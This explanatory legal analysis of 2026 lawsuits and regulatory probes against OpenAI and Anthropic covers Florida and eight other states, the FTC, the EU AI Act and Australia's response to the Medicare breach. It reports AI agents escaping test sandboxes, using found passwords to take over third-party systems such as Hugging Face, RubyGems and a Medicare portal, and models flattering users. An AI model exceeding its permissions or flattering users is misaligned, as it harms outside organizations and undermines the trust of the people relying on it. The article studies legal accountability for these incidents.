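Florida could copy that approach by seeking an order that bars OpenAI from offering a model to Floridians unless outsiders have checked its safeguards. Such an order would regulate sales in Florida, and OpenAI would have to choose between arranging the checks and leaving a large market. The order that Uthmeier requested is much harder to defend because it would apply even to a model that OpenAI trained in Texas, tested in San Francisco and never released in Florida. It would also let a single county judge set a national rule, and a judge in another state could issue an incompatible order.

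A temporary injunction would also be hard to enforce. If OpenAI ignored it, the Florida court could hold the company in contempt and fine it. California courts must generally respect final judgments from other states, but a temporary injunction is not final, so Florida could not count on their help in shutting down a training run.

### Altman's own calls for a slowdown

Uthmeier argues that OpenAI already agrees with him. Stan reported that Florida calls this a rare injunction that the defendants "themselves have publicly endorsed" and says they "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". In a video, Uthmeier said that if Altman meant what he had said about slowing down, "he can join our ask to the court".

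The statements are useful evidence. A court can generally admit a party's own statements when its opponent offers them, and Altman will find it hard to dismiss concern about new models as far-fetched after expressing it himself. The statements may also help show that OpenAI knew about the danger, which matters for gross negligence and for penalties that depend on wilful conduct.

But a company can support an industry-wide slowdown and still not want to stop while its competitors continue. Anthropic gave much the same reason for loosening its own commitment to pause. Florida's lawsuit would stop only OpenAI. Supporting a slowdown also doesn't make a company's conduct illegal, so a judge would still need to find that OpenAI had probably broken Florida law.

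Florida also overstates what OpenAI has admitted. Uthmeier says OpenAI has admitted it cannot regulate its own technology, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI has made the serious admission that its agents escaped control on many occasions. But it has not admitted that it cannot run a safe test, and it has since released models on the basis that its safeguards are sufficient.

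### OpenAI's answers and the free-speech defence

OpenAI responded to the June complaint by citing its protections for minors and the retirement of GPT-4o. It also said its models had repeatedly encouraged the individuals involved in two shootings cited in the complaint to seek real-world support, according to an Associated Press report in Country Classics 103.1's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*. That may be true, but it may not help OpenAI much if the same conversations also contained practical advice.

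OpenAI has set out more of its legal defence in private cases. In May, the widow of a man killed in the Florida State University shooting sued the company in federal court, as Martin (2026) reported in *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. OpenAI invoked the First Amendment's free-speech protections, and the widow replied that they cannot shield the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. OpenAI has also asked the court to dismiss three suits over the shooting, arguing that it is not liable when a criminal uses factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

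The defence rests on a real principle, since courts rarely hold a publisher liable for what a reader does with a book, and libraries are full of facts about guns. In *Rice v. Paladin* (1997), a federal appeals court made an exception and allowed a lawsuit over a manual for contract killers. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the argument, that it intended to help criminals, and OpenAI has made no such concession. However, a chatbot, unlike a book, can answer follow-up questions from someone who sounds as if he is planning an attack.

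The most similar ruling so far helps the plaintiffs. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, refused to dismiss claims against Character.AI over a teenage boy's suicide (Akin Gump, *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*, 2025). Character.AI had compared itself to the makers of Dungeons & Dragons and an Ozzy Osbourne song, who had faced similar lawsuits over suicides. "The medium makes no difference," its lawyer argued, according to Courthouse News. Conway was "not prepared to hold" that a language model's output is speech. She also let product claims proceed where they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed.

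Conway's ruling came at an early stage and does not bind the Highlands County court. The free-speech group FIRE calls her First Amendment analysis "cursory" in its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. The criticism has some merit, because she did not need to decide whether a chatbot itself has rights. Users have a right to receive information, and chatbot makers can rely on that right too, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* explains.

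A free speech defense would help OpenAI most against the ban on minors, because the Supreme Court has held that children have their own First Amendment rights. It would also be a serious objection to an order that changed ChatGPT's wording, such as its use of "I". It would barely help against the deception claim, because the Constitution does not protect misleading advertising. Florida's modest requests are therefore safer from this defense too.

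### The lawsuit by Public Citizen and other nonprofits

On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking an even broader order that would block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They allege that the companies are knowingly building technology that poses catastrophic risks to humanity, according to CBS News's *OpenAI countersues Apple over allegations of stealing trade secrets*.

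Like Florida, the nonprofits quote the companies' leaders on the dangers of AI. Their choice of court and defendants avoids two of Florida's problems. Most of the five defendants are based in California, so a California court would be applying local law to largely local work. An order against all five would also partly answer the complaint that a careful company loses out by stopping alone, though developers in China and elsewhere would continue.

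Florida's attorney general can sue on the public's behalf, but a nonprofit that sues under California's unfair-competition law must have lost money or property because of the conduct it challenges. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court held that an organization can meet this requirement by diverting staff time and other resources to counter a threat to its mission. Public Citizen might qualify if it can show what it spent in response to the companies' conduct, apart from the cost of the lawsuit. Even then, it could not collect civil penalties, which only public prosecutors can seek.

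The companies will probably argue that legislators should decide whether to prohibit frontier development. California's legislature considered catastrophic risk when it passed SB 53, and it chose to require frameworks and reports instead. California courts can also decline to hear an unfair-competition claim that would force them to make complex economic policy, as deciding how capable an AI model may be would. The nonprofits could reply that SB 53 does not declare frontier development safe, and that legislators did not know in 2025 how often agents would escape from their tests.

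## The states' subpoena and the Federal Trade Commission's investigation

Florida and California each took OpenAI to court on their own. Other attorneys general worked in groups, first sending letters to the whole industry and then a subpoena to OpenAI. The FTC began its own investigation, which also covers Anthropic, in the summer of 2026. Neither the joint state investigation nor the FTC's appears to have produced a settlement by early December.

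### Two letters to the industry

On 25 August 2025, attorneys general from 42 states and two territories wrote to AI companies, including Meta, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, about children who use chatbots. According to the National Association of Attorneys General, press investigations had found chatbots holding sexually suggestive conversations with minors and manipulating them emotionally. The attorneys general told the companies to take the care that a parent would, but proposed no enforcement action.

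A second letter, in December 2025, was much more specific. Forty-two attorneys general wrote to 13 companies about answers that feed users' delusions and about sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. They asked each company to commit by 16 January 2026 to a list of measures, including:

- tests for sycophantic and delusional answers before a model's release;
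- audits by outsiders who could publish their findings without the company's approval;
- direct notices to users who had received such answers.

The companies could ignore the deadline without penalty, but both agreeing and refusing carried some legal risk. A company that agreed would have made a new public promise, enforceable under consumer-protection law, and one that refused might later have to explain to a court why it had thought the measures unnecessary.

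### What the subpoena demands

OpenAI received a subpoena from a coalition of attorneys general on Friday, 12 June 2026. Goddard (2026), in *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General*, quotes the Wall Street Journal's list of the subjects on which it demands documents:

- advertising;
- how OpenAI engages and retains users;
- its handling of consumer data and health data;
- its activities involving minors and older people;
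- its deep learning models;
- sycophancy;
- company policies.

The documents on sycophancy could be some of the most useful to the states, especially alongside those on retention. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o too flattering, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI said that users in a trial had liked the update, but that some expert testers had found the model's behavior slightly off, and that it had no specific test for sycophancy before the launch. The states can now ask for the test results and messages behind that account.

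Suppose a company finds that a more agreeable version of its chatbot brings 2% more users back the following week. A safety researcher then reports that the same version encourages a manic user to stop taking medication. If managers release it anyway to gain the extra returning users, the company's records give the states strong evidence of an unfair practice, but the same records help the company if managers hold it back.

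The number of states involved is unclear. The Associated Press reported only that "several states" had sent the subpoena, and none of the dozen attorneys general it emailed had replied when Condon (2026) wrote *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*. HNGN's *A coalition of state attorneys general is investigating OpenAI over ChatGPT* (2026) mentions "dozens of states" and says New York served the subpoena. Stan (2026) puts the number at 42 in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*, but that figure may come from the December letter, which 42 attorneys general signed. No attorney general appears to have confirmed any of these accounts.

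OpenAI did not publicly contest the investigation. It said it took the concerns seriously and would "engage constructively" with the attorneys general, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). It also pointed to its age prediction, parental controls and ban on advertising aimed at children. Miller reported in *US state AGs' probe into ChatGPT adds to growing legal pressure* (2026) that OpenAI was working with the state offices by the following Monday.

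### How a multistate investigation works

Each attorney general acts under their own state's consumer law, and the states coordinate by agreement because no single official has the power to investigate on behalf of several of them. A few states usually form an executive committee, which drafts the demands, reads the documents and negotiates with the company. The others may lend staff or wait for the result. A confidentiality agreement allows the states to share what the company hands over.

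This arrangement helps small states most, because few of them could afford their own experts on how a company trains a language model. It also helps the company, which can negotiate with one committee instead of dozens of offices. In exchange, the company often signs a tolling agreement, which pauses the states' deadlines for suing so they can keep investigating without rushing to court.

Some investigations end quietly without action. Most of the successful ones end in a settlement. Each state files nearly identical terms in its own courts or signs them as a formal assurance from the company, and the states divide the money. A state that considers the terms too weak can sue alone instead of signing.

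If negotiations fail, the states sue. Attorneys general announced an investigation of Instagram's effects on young people in November 2021, and 42 of them sued its owner, Meta, in October 2023. In August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement that ended a trial and resolved claims by nearly every state (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Meta also agreed to stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram. The settlement did not bind other companies, but Meta quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar measures.

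### Eight states sue separately

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in its own state court. All except Kansas and Montana had signed the August 2025 letter. It is not publicly known which of the eight, if any, took part in the June subpoena. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that Florida and British Columbia had already sued OpenAI, that seven of the eight states have Republican attorneys general, and that the coalition that sued Meta was much larger.

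Most of the allegations resemble Florida's. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice and coaches people to harm themselves or others while pretending to be compassionate. Arizona adds that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents, friends or the authorities.

Arkansas goes further and asks the court to stop OpenAI from testing its most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that its safeguards work, according to *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026). The state also wants a ban on models that can improve themselves until OpenAI shows that they will act in line with human values. A court could check whether a monitor had approved a safeguard, but it would have much more trouble deciding whether a model's values were acceptable, because there is no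 agreed test for that.

Arkansas seeks $10,000 per violation, and another $10,000 for each violation that hurt an older or disabled person. The June subpoena's questions about older users would matter under a law like this, because OpenAI's penalty for a misleading statement could double if it harmed an older person.

By suing alone, Arkansas kept control of what it asked for. A joint case would probably have sought narrower orders, since dozens of attorneys general would have had to agree on them. With separate suits, however, eight judges may interpret the same statement about ChatGPT differently, and OpenAI can use its wins in one state to argue against the other states.

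OpenAI replied that it wanted to work with the states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". It said that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so to learn, find information, build skills or be productive, and that teenagers on average spend under 15 minutes a day on it. Those figures suggest that most teenagers use it sensibly, but the lawsuits concern a small minority. If 99 teenagers spend ten minutes a day on a chatbot and one spends eight hours, the average is still under 15 minutes.

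### What the FTC has confirmed

The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, as Walker reported in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (2026). According to Walker, the investigation began before 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* dates the start to the summer. If both are right, the FTC opened the investigation between June and 21 July, and OpenAI's disclosure did not prompt it.

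On 14 October, the same day as the eight lawsuits, the FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. Much of what the public knows about the demands comes from one unnamed source in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The table separates what the FTC has confirmed from what others have reported.

| Point | Basis |
|---|---|
| The FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies | FTC spokesperson |
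| It sent demands to OpenAI and Anthropic in October | FTC spokesperson |
| Each demand runs to more than 50 pages | Curi's unnamed source |
| The demands cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies | Curi's unnamed source; Anthropic has described similar subjects in its share-offering documents |
| Anthropic executives, and individuals at other AI companies, have received demands to testify | FTC spokesperson |
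| The investigation also involves METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models | Semafor |

Curi's source also said that the FTC planned to question top executives. On 26 October the agency confirmed that it had sent demands for their testimony, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). The confirmation is some reason to trust the rest of the source's account.

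*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the FTC's investigation includes METR. Even if the FTC does not suspect METR of anything, an outside evaluator's files could be valuable because they might show what a company learned about a model before releasing it. But companies may share less with evaluators if they expect the government to read what they share.

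The combination of subjects suits a deception case, because the FTC has to compare what a company told customers with what it knew. For example, a company might tell businesses on its sales page that its AI agent stays within the permissions they give it, even though it had watched its agents exceed their permissions the month before. The FTC would need both the sales page and the company's incident records to show this.

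FTC demands do not always lead to a lawsuit. In July 2023, the agency sent OpenAI a roughly 20-page demand covering false statements that ChatGPT made about people and a bug that exposed some users' data. More than three years later, the agency does not appear to have brought a case.

### Challenging and enforcing a demand

A company that objects to a demand must first discuss its objections with FTC staff, normally within 14 days. It can then petition the commissioners within 20 days of service. For demands served on 14 October, the deadline to petition was 3 November, unless the staff extended it.

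Few petitions succeed, partly because the commissioners authorised the investigation. The petitions also become public, so filing one reveals what the FTC wants and why the company objects to providing it. Most companies therefore negotiate with the staff over dates, search terms and which employees' files to search.

Walker reported that by late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside security researchers were examining tens of thousands of potential incidents. If the FTC asked for every document about each of them, a company could fairly argue that the burden was excessive and offer a sample. It would have a much weaker argument for withholding its records of the few cases in which agents took over another organization's systems.

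If bargaining fails and the FTC goes to court, the judge decides only whether the demand is lawful and not unduly burdensome, not whether the company misled anyone. The FTC usually wins, but the court case can give the company several more months.

Testimony is harder for a company to control than documents. An executive testifies under oath, with a lawyer present, and FTC staff can follow up on an evasive answer. If asked who approved a release despite a failed test, the executive has to answer, claim a legal privilege or admit to not knowing. Any of these responses could help the FTC decide whom to question next.

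### What the FTC can win

The FTC's main remedy is an order governing a company's future conduct. The order can prohibit the company from repeating a misleading claim and require it to set up a safety programme, undergo outside assessments and keep records. The FTC's administrative orders typically last 20 years, far longer than any safety framework has gone without revision.

It is harder for the FTC to obtain money for a first violation. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the section of the FTC Act under which the agency seeks injunctions does not let it recover consumers' losses. To get refunds in an ordinary deception case, the FTC must first win an administrative order and then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the practice was dishonest or fraudulent. That would be difficult in a dispute over what "safe" or "adequate"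 means in a technical document.

Children's privacy is an exception, because the FTC can seek civil penalties for a first violation of COPPA, the federal law at issue in Florida's case. The maximum in 2025 was $53,088 per violation. The privacy part of the investigation may expose the companies to larger immediate penalties than the part about escaped agents, even though the escapes attracted more attention.

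A company that settles without paying can still face large penalties later, because each violation of a final order carries the same maximum. If the company is a year late with a required assessment and a court counts each day as a violation, the penalty could reach about $19 million. If a court counts a misleading message to 100,000 users as 100,000 violations, the maximum is $5.3 billion.

### Facebook's consent order as a model

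In 2012 Facebook accepted a consent order from the FTC over claims that it had told users they could keep information private and then repeatedly allowed others to see it. The company paid nothing, but it agreed not to misrepresent its privacy practices, to run a privacy programme, and to hire an outside assessor every two years for 20 years.

In 2019 the FTC alleged that Facebook had broken the order, partly by misleading users about how much data their friends' apps could collect. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept much stricter terms:

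- it had to review the privacy risks of every new or modified product before launch and record its decisions;
- a committee of independent directors had to oversee privacy;
- Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, had to certify compliance every quarter and could face personal penalties for a false certification;
- it had to report any incident that compromised the data of 500 or more users within 30 days.

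An AI version could require a written risk review before each new model, naming the person who accepted each remaining risk. It could also require a report within 30 days whenever an agent broke into an outside system, including break-ins that SB 53 probably does not cover, such as one that hurts nobody, does little damage and involves no deception of the developer. Such an order would settle in advance some of the questions that made the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute difficult. Its terms would stay useful as models changed because they would govern how the company makes decisions rather than name particular tests.

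The assessor would probably be the weak point. In 2017 Facebook's assessor, the accounting firm PwC, reported to the FTC that the company's privacy controls were working, although Facebook had known since 2015 that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained its users' data. PwC relied heavily on what Facebook told it. An assessor of an AI company would need direct access to models, logs and staff, and the expertise to judge whether a test was sound.

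### Anthropic's disclosures

OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately answer reporters when the FTC confirmed the investigation, according to Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). We can infer little from their silence, since both were preparing to sell shares and securities rules restrict what companies can say at such a time. Two days before the FTC's confirmation, OpenAI had halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results in safety tests, a decision it can cite to show that its test results affect what it releases.

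Anthropic addressed the FTC's demand in its share offering filings, warning that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models. Design changes are plausible because the FTC can order safeguards as well as restrict advertising. For instance, it might require an agent to ask for permission before using a password it has found.

Something similar has happened. Almazora's *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in the same documents that four models had broken out of their test environments and reached real computer systems, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. An error during cybersecurity testing with an outside partner had left the environment connected to the internet. One early model, working on an impossible task, found a stored password and took administrator control of a third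 party's system. It then collected more credentials, changed settings and viewed one person's personal data.

Anthropic said it had notified everyone affected and found no sign that the models had tried to evade human oversight. It also suspended some cybersecurity evaluations before release. The harm appears to have been small, so the FTC would struggle to show substantial injury from this incident alone. The agency may be more interested in when Anthropic learned of the escapes and what it told customers about its safeguards at the time.

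### Whether the investigation is political

Anthropic also told investors that its views on AI safety could lead to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). The company had reason to worry, because it had fallen out with the Department of War over military use of Claude. Fortune (2026) reported that in June Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that every passing day proved the department right to have removed Anthropic. That month the administration also ordered the company to stop offering two models to users abroad.

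The FTC has limited independence from the White House. President Trump dismissed its two Democratic commissioners in March 2025. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs the president's AI task force, and the agency is involved in the administration's effort to override state AI laws. Ferguson has accused AI companies of trying to panic Americans into supporting rules that would give the leading companies a "moat" against smaller competitors. Curi thought the demand for testimony appeared to confirm Anthropic's prediction, because Anthropic was the only company whose executives the FTC had publicly named as recipients.

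The FTC does not appear to have answered the accusation directly. It could point out that OpenAI, which had better relations with the administration, received a demand for documents on the same day as Anthropic. Individuals at other companies have also received demands to testify. And Anthropic's account of its escaped models would give any consumer-protection agency a reason to ask questions. Political hostility may have influenced how hard the FTC pressed Anthropic, but the public evidence does not show that hostility prompted the investigation.

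A company that could prove retaliation might block a demand before having to comply. In August 2025 a federal judge temporarily blocked an FTC demand to Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog, finding that the demand was probably retaliation for the group's reporting about X. The judge relied partly on senior FTC officials' hostile remarks about the group. The FTC appealed. Anthropic would have a harder case because the FTC can tie its questions to computer intrusions that the company admits, whereas Media Matters had mainly published criticism. A public fight would also come at a bad time for Anthropic, which is courting investors.

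### The planned share offerings

Anthropic announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted draft papers for a share offering. OpenAI filed preliminary papers days before the states' subpoena arrived. By late October Anthropic's papers were public. The company was pitching investors on one of the largest offerings in history on the day the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

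Under federal securities law, investors who buy shares in an offering can sue over a materially false statement in the registration documents, including one about safety, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Anthropic therefore had a strong reason to describe the FTC's demand and its models' escapes in detail. Reuters put the section on risks at about 94 pages. Regulators can read it too, so an admission that protects the company from shareholder lawsuits may help the FTC or an attorney general make a case against it.

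The effect on the share price could also matter more than any fine. If a company expects to be worth $500 billion, a 1% fall in its share price costs its owners $5 billion, as much as Facebook paid in 2019. That gives regulators leverage in the weeks before an offering, when a company would like to tell investors that an investigation is over. But a company that settled quickly would have to tell the same investors about an order that might last 20 years, so Anthropic might reasonably prefer to list an open investigation among its risks.

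Selling shares may also make it harder for an AI company to slow down for safety. Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed the initial training of its next frontier model for more than a month while it improved protection against theft of its model weights. It warned that similar pauses could delay revenue and let competitors pull ahead. Shareholders may press it not to pause again, but those who bought after reading that warning would struggle to claim that Anthropic had misled them about these risks.

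## The EU's AI Act and Australia's response to the Medicare breach

American officials have mostly pursued AI companies under laws that predate chatbots. The European Union has a dedicated AI law, the AI Act, and a specialist regulator, the AI Office, within the European Commission, the EU's executive. Australia had no dedicated AI law in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The EU and Australia then both spent months questioning OpenAI about similar break-ins.

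### What the AI Act requires

The Act's strictest rules for models apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities could seriously harm public health, safety or society on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in SB 53, so the European rules cover more models. Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to:

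- evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing;
- assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from its development, sale or use;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay";
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

Article 55 is more demanding than SB 53 because it directly requires companies to reduce risk, and the Commission can decide that a company's framework is not strict enough.

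These duties began on 2 August 2025. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were already on sale when the duties began, but this exception matters less every month because companies replace models so quickly. It does not cover GPT-6 Astra or any other model released in 2026.

The Digital Omnibus, the July 2026 amendment that banned nudification apps, also postponed the duties on high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It did not postpone enforcement against general-purpose models. The Commission's original proposal would also have had the AI Office supervise AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. This would have widened the office's work without weakening Article 55.

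### What the Commission can do

The European Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Commission can demand documents and information, and can fine a company that does not respond or gives a misleading answer. If the answers are insufficient, or the Commission's panel of scientists warns of a systemic risk, the AI Office can conduct its own evaluation of the model. It can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.

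The Commission can then require the company to comply with the Act. If an evaluation raises a serious and well-supported concern about systemic risk, the Commission can also require measures to reduce that risk. Its strongest power is to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it from sale or recall it. Before ordering any of this, the Commission can negotiate commitments with the company and make them binding, much as the FTC does with a consent order.

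Unlike the FTC, the Commission can itself fine a company for a first violation, and the company then has to challenge the fine in the EU's courts. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million for companies with turnover below €500 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with revenue of $20 billion, 3% is $600 million, or 600 times the maximum for one violation of SB 53. The Commission must also show that the company acted intentionally or negligently.

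Withdrawal would work for a model that runs on the company's own servers, because the company could switch off access for European customers. It would work much less well for a model whose weights people had already downloaded. It would also do little about the kind of accident that hit Hugging Face, since a company could stop selling a model in Europe and keep testing it in San Francisco.

### How the Code of Practice turns a framework into evidence

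Article 55 does not specify how many tests are enough or what a safeguard must achieve. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, fills in much of the detail. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

A company that signs this chapter must write a safety framework and give it to the AI Office. The framework must define risk tiers, the safeguards for each and the point at which the remaining risk is acceptable. For each new model, the company must also submit a report that applies the framework and justifies the release. Every signatory must assess the four risks that OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers, including cyber offence and loss of control.

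The Act lets companies rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance. If a company's framework requires outsiders to test a model for hacking ability, the company can answer the Commission's questions about Article 55 by showing the framework and the test report. If the company skipped the test, the Commission can use the framework as evidence against it. The Commission can still find that a company carried out the Code badly, so following it is not a complete defence.

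This means that in disputes such as the Midas Project's complaint about missing risk tiers, the AI Office, unlike the public, can check whether the tiers appear in the confidential reports that the Code requires.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Companies that refuse to sign must still comply with Article 55. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* notes that the AI Office expects companies to sign the Code or comply in another way. A company that does not sign therefore has to design its own proof of compliance and persuade the Commission to accept it.

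### Enforcement since August

European Commission officials were talking to OpenAI and Anthropic on 31 July, two days before the Commission could compel the companies to answer, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Anthropic had just disclosed that its models had hacked into three organizations during testing.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. They went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026). The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about Article 55.

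On 11 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) observed in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents. But the Commission would find it hard to justify a recall without first evaluating the model, and it does not appear to have announced an evaluation of any model.

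By 9 October, the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the cyberattacks, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Both companies had voluntarily supplied documents, which the AI Office considered insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The same day, its Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss of control and on how well developers can monitor their models, according to the European Commission.

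The Commission had not opened formal proceedings against the two companies, although Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the matter as an EU investigation of them. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing to open proceedings in December or January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). Four months after its powers began, the Commission had not announced any fines or orders under the general-purpose model rules.

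Staffing may be part of the reason. Virkkunen said earlier in the year that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, Agence Europe reported. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). That is roughly one evaluator for each company that received a request in August. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commission was adding 38 people to the office. The Commission can also draw on the Scientific Panel's 60 independent experts, but they have other jobs.

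### Whether the Act covers an escape during testing

The companies' strongest legal argument is that the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers raised it in October because the break-ins at Hugging Face and at the three organizations that Anthropic's models attacked all happened during tests.

The Commission has two good replies. First, Article 55 expressly covers systemic risks that come from a model's "development", which would mean little if everything that happened in a laboratory were exempt. Second, the exemption covers only the period before a model goes on sale. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already available in Europe when it took part in the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI would struggle to argue that the test took place before then. OpenAI's argument is stronger for the unreleased model that took part in the same attack.

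The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. An attack on a real company after an accidental escape fits that definition poorly, because OpenAI did not intend its models to leave the sandbox.

OpenAI's duties under Article 55 were already in force in July, but the provision on fines applied only from 2 August, so OpenAI could argue that the Commission may not punish earlier conduct. That argument would not protect it if the same weaknesses continued into August, or if it gave the AI Office misleading answers afterwards.

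The Commission has also asked whether the break-ins affected organizations based in the EU. Hugging Face has French founders and an office in Paris, but its headquarters are in New York. The German wiki that a swarm of OpenAI's agents hijacked earlier in 2026 may be a clearer European victim. Nolan (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed that incident only after Reuters published a story about it.

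### The duty to report incidents

The Act's definition of a serious incident mainly covers death, serious injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A break-in that exposes a few files may involve none of these. The Code also gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, even if nobody was injured, a rule that has no equivalent in SB 53.

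OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the AI Act, Euractiv reported. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* says the company did not file a formal report about its agents' attack on RubyGems, the software distribution service. The Commission knew about the attack and was in contact with OpenAI. Euractiv added that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before it must be reported. The Commission could settle much of that uncertainty by publishing examples, which would be quicker than litigating with OpenAI.

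### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency, it hacked into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November.

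OpenAI told the Australian government about the break-in on 10 September, 83 days after it happened. Its security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past evaluation and training runs. The company took up to 54 days to find the break-in and at least another 29 to report it.

OpenAI emailed the report to an address where Services Australia, which runs Medicare, receives cybersecurity tips from the public. OpenAI wrote that its model had run commands on the server without an account or password. The model had read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model accessed patient records, personal information or passwords.

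Nobody at Services Australia noticed the email for almost 36 hours. Its staff confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, but the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about the breach until nine days after the email. The public learned of it on 24 September. Australian officials were therefore responsible for some of the delay, though for much less of it than OpenAI was.

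Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the hack in a speech at the United Nations and told Altman he was disappointed by the late disclosure. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, also reported that the incident might have compromised three other government systems. Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026) quoted Albanese as saying OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach.

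### The Australian laws that applied

The law firm Sparke Helmore has examined how Australia's criminal and privacy laws might apply when an AI model gains unauthorised access to data. Both sets of laws have large gaps in a case like this one.

Australia's Criminal Code prohibits unauthorised access to restricted data, but the offender must intend the access and know that it is unauthorised. No public evidence suggests that anyone at OpenAI wanted the AI agent to enter the portal. Under an unusual rule, the Code can attribute intent to a company whose corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. Prosecutors would still need to attribute the act itself to the company through an employee, officer or agent. An "agent" in this sense is a person or company that acts for another, so software would probably not qualify.

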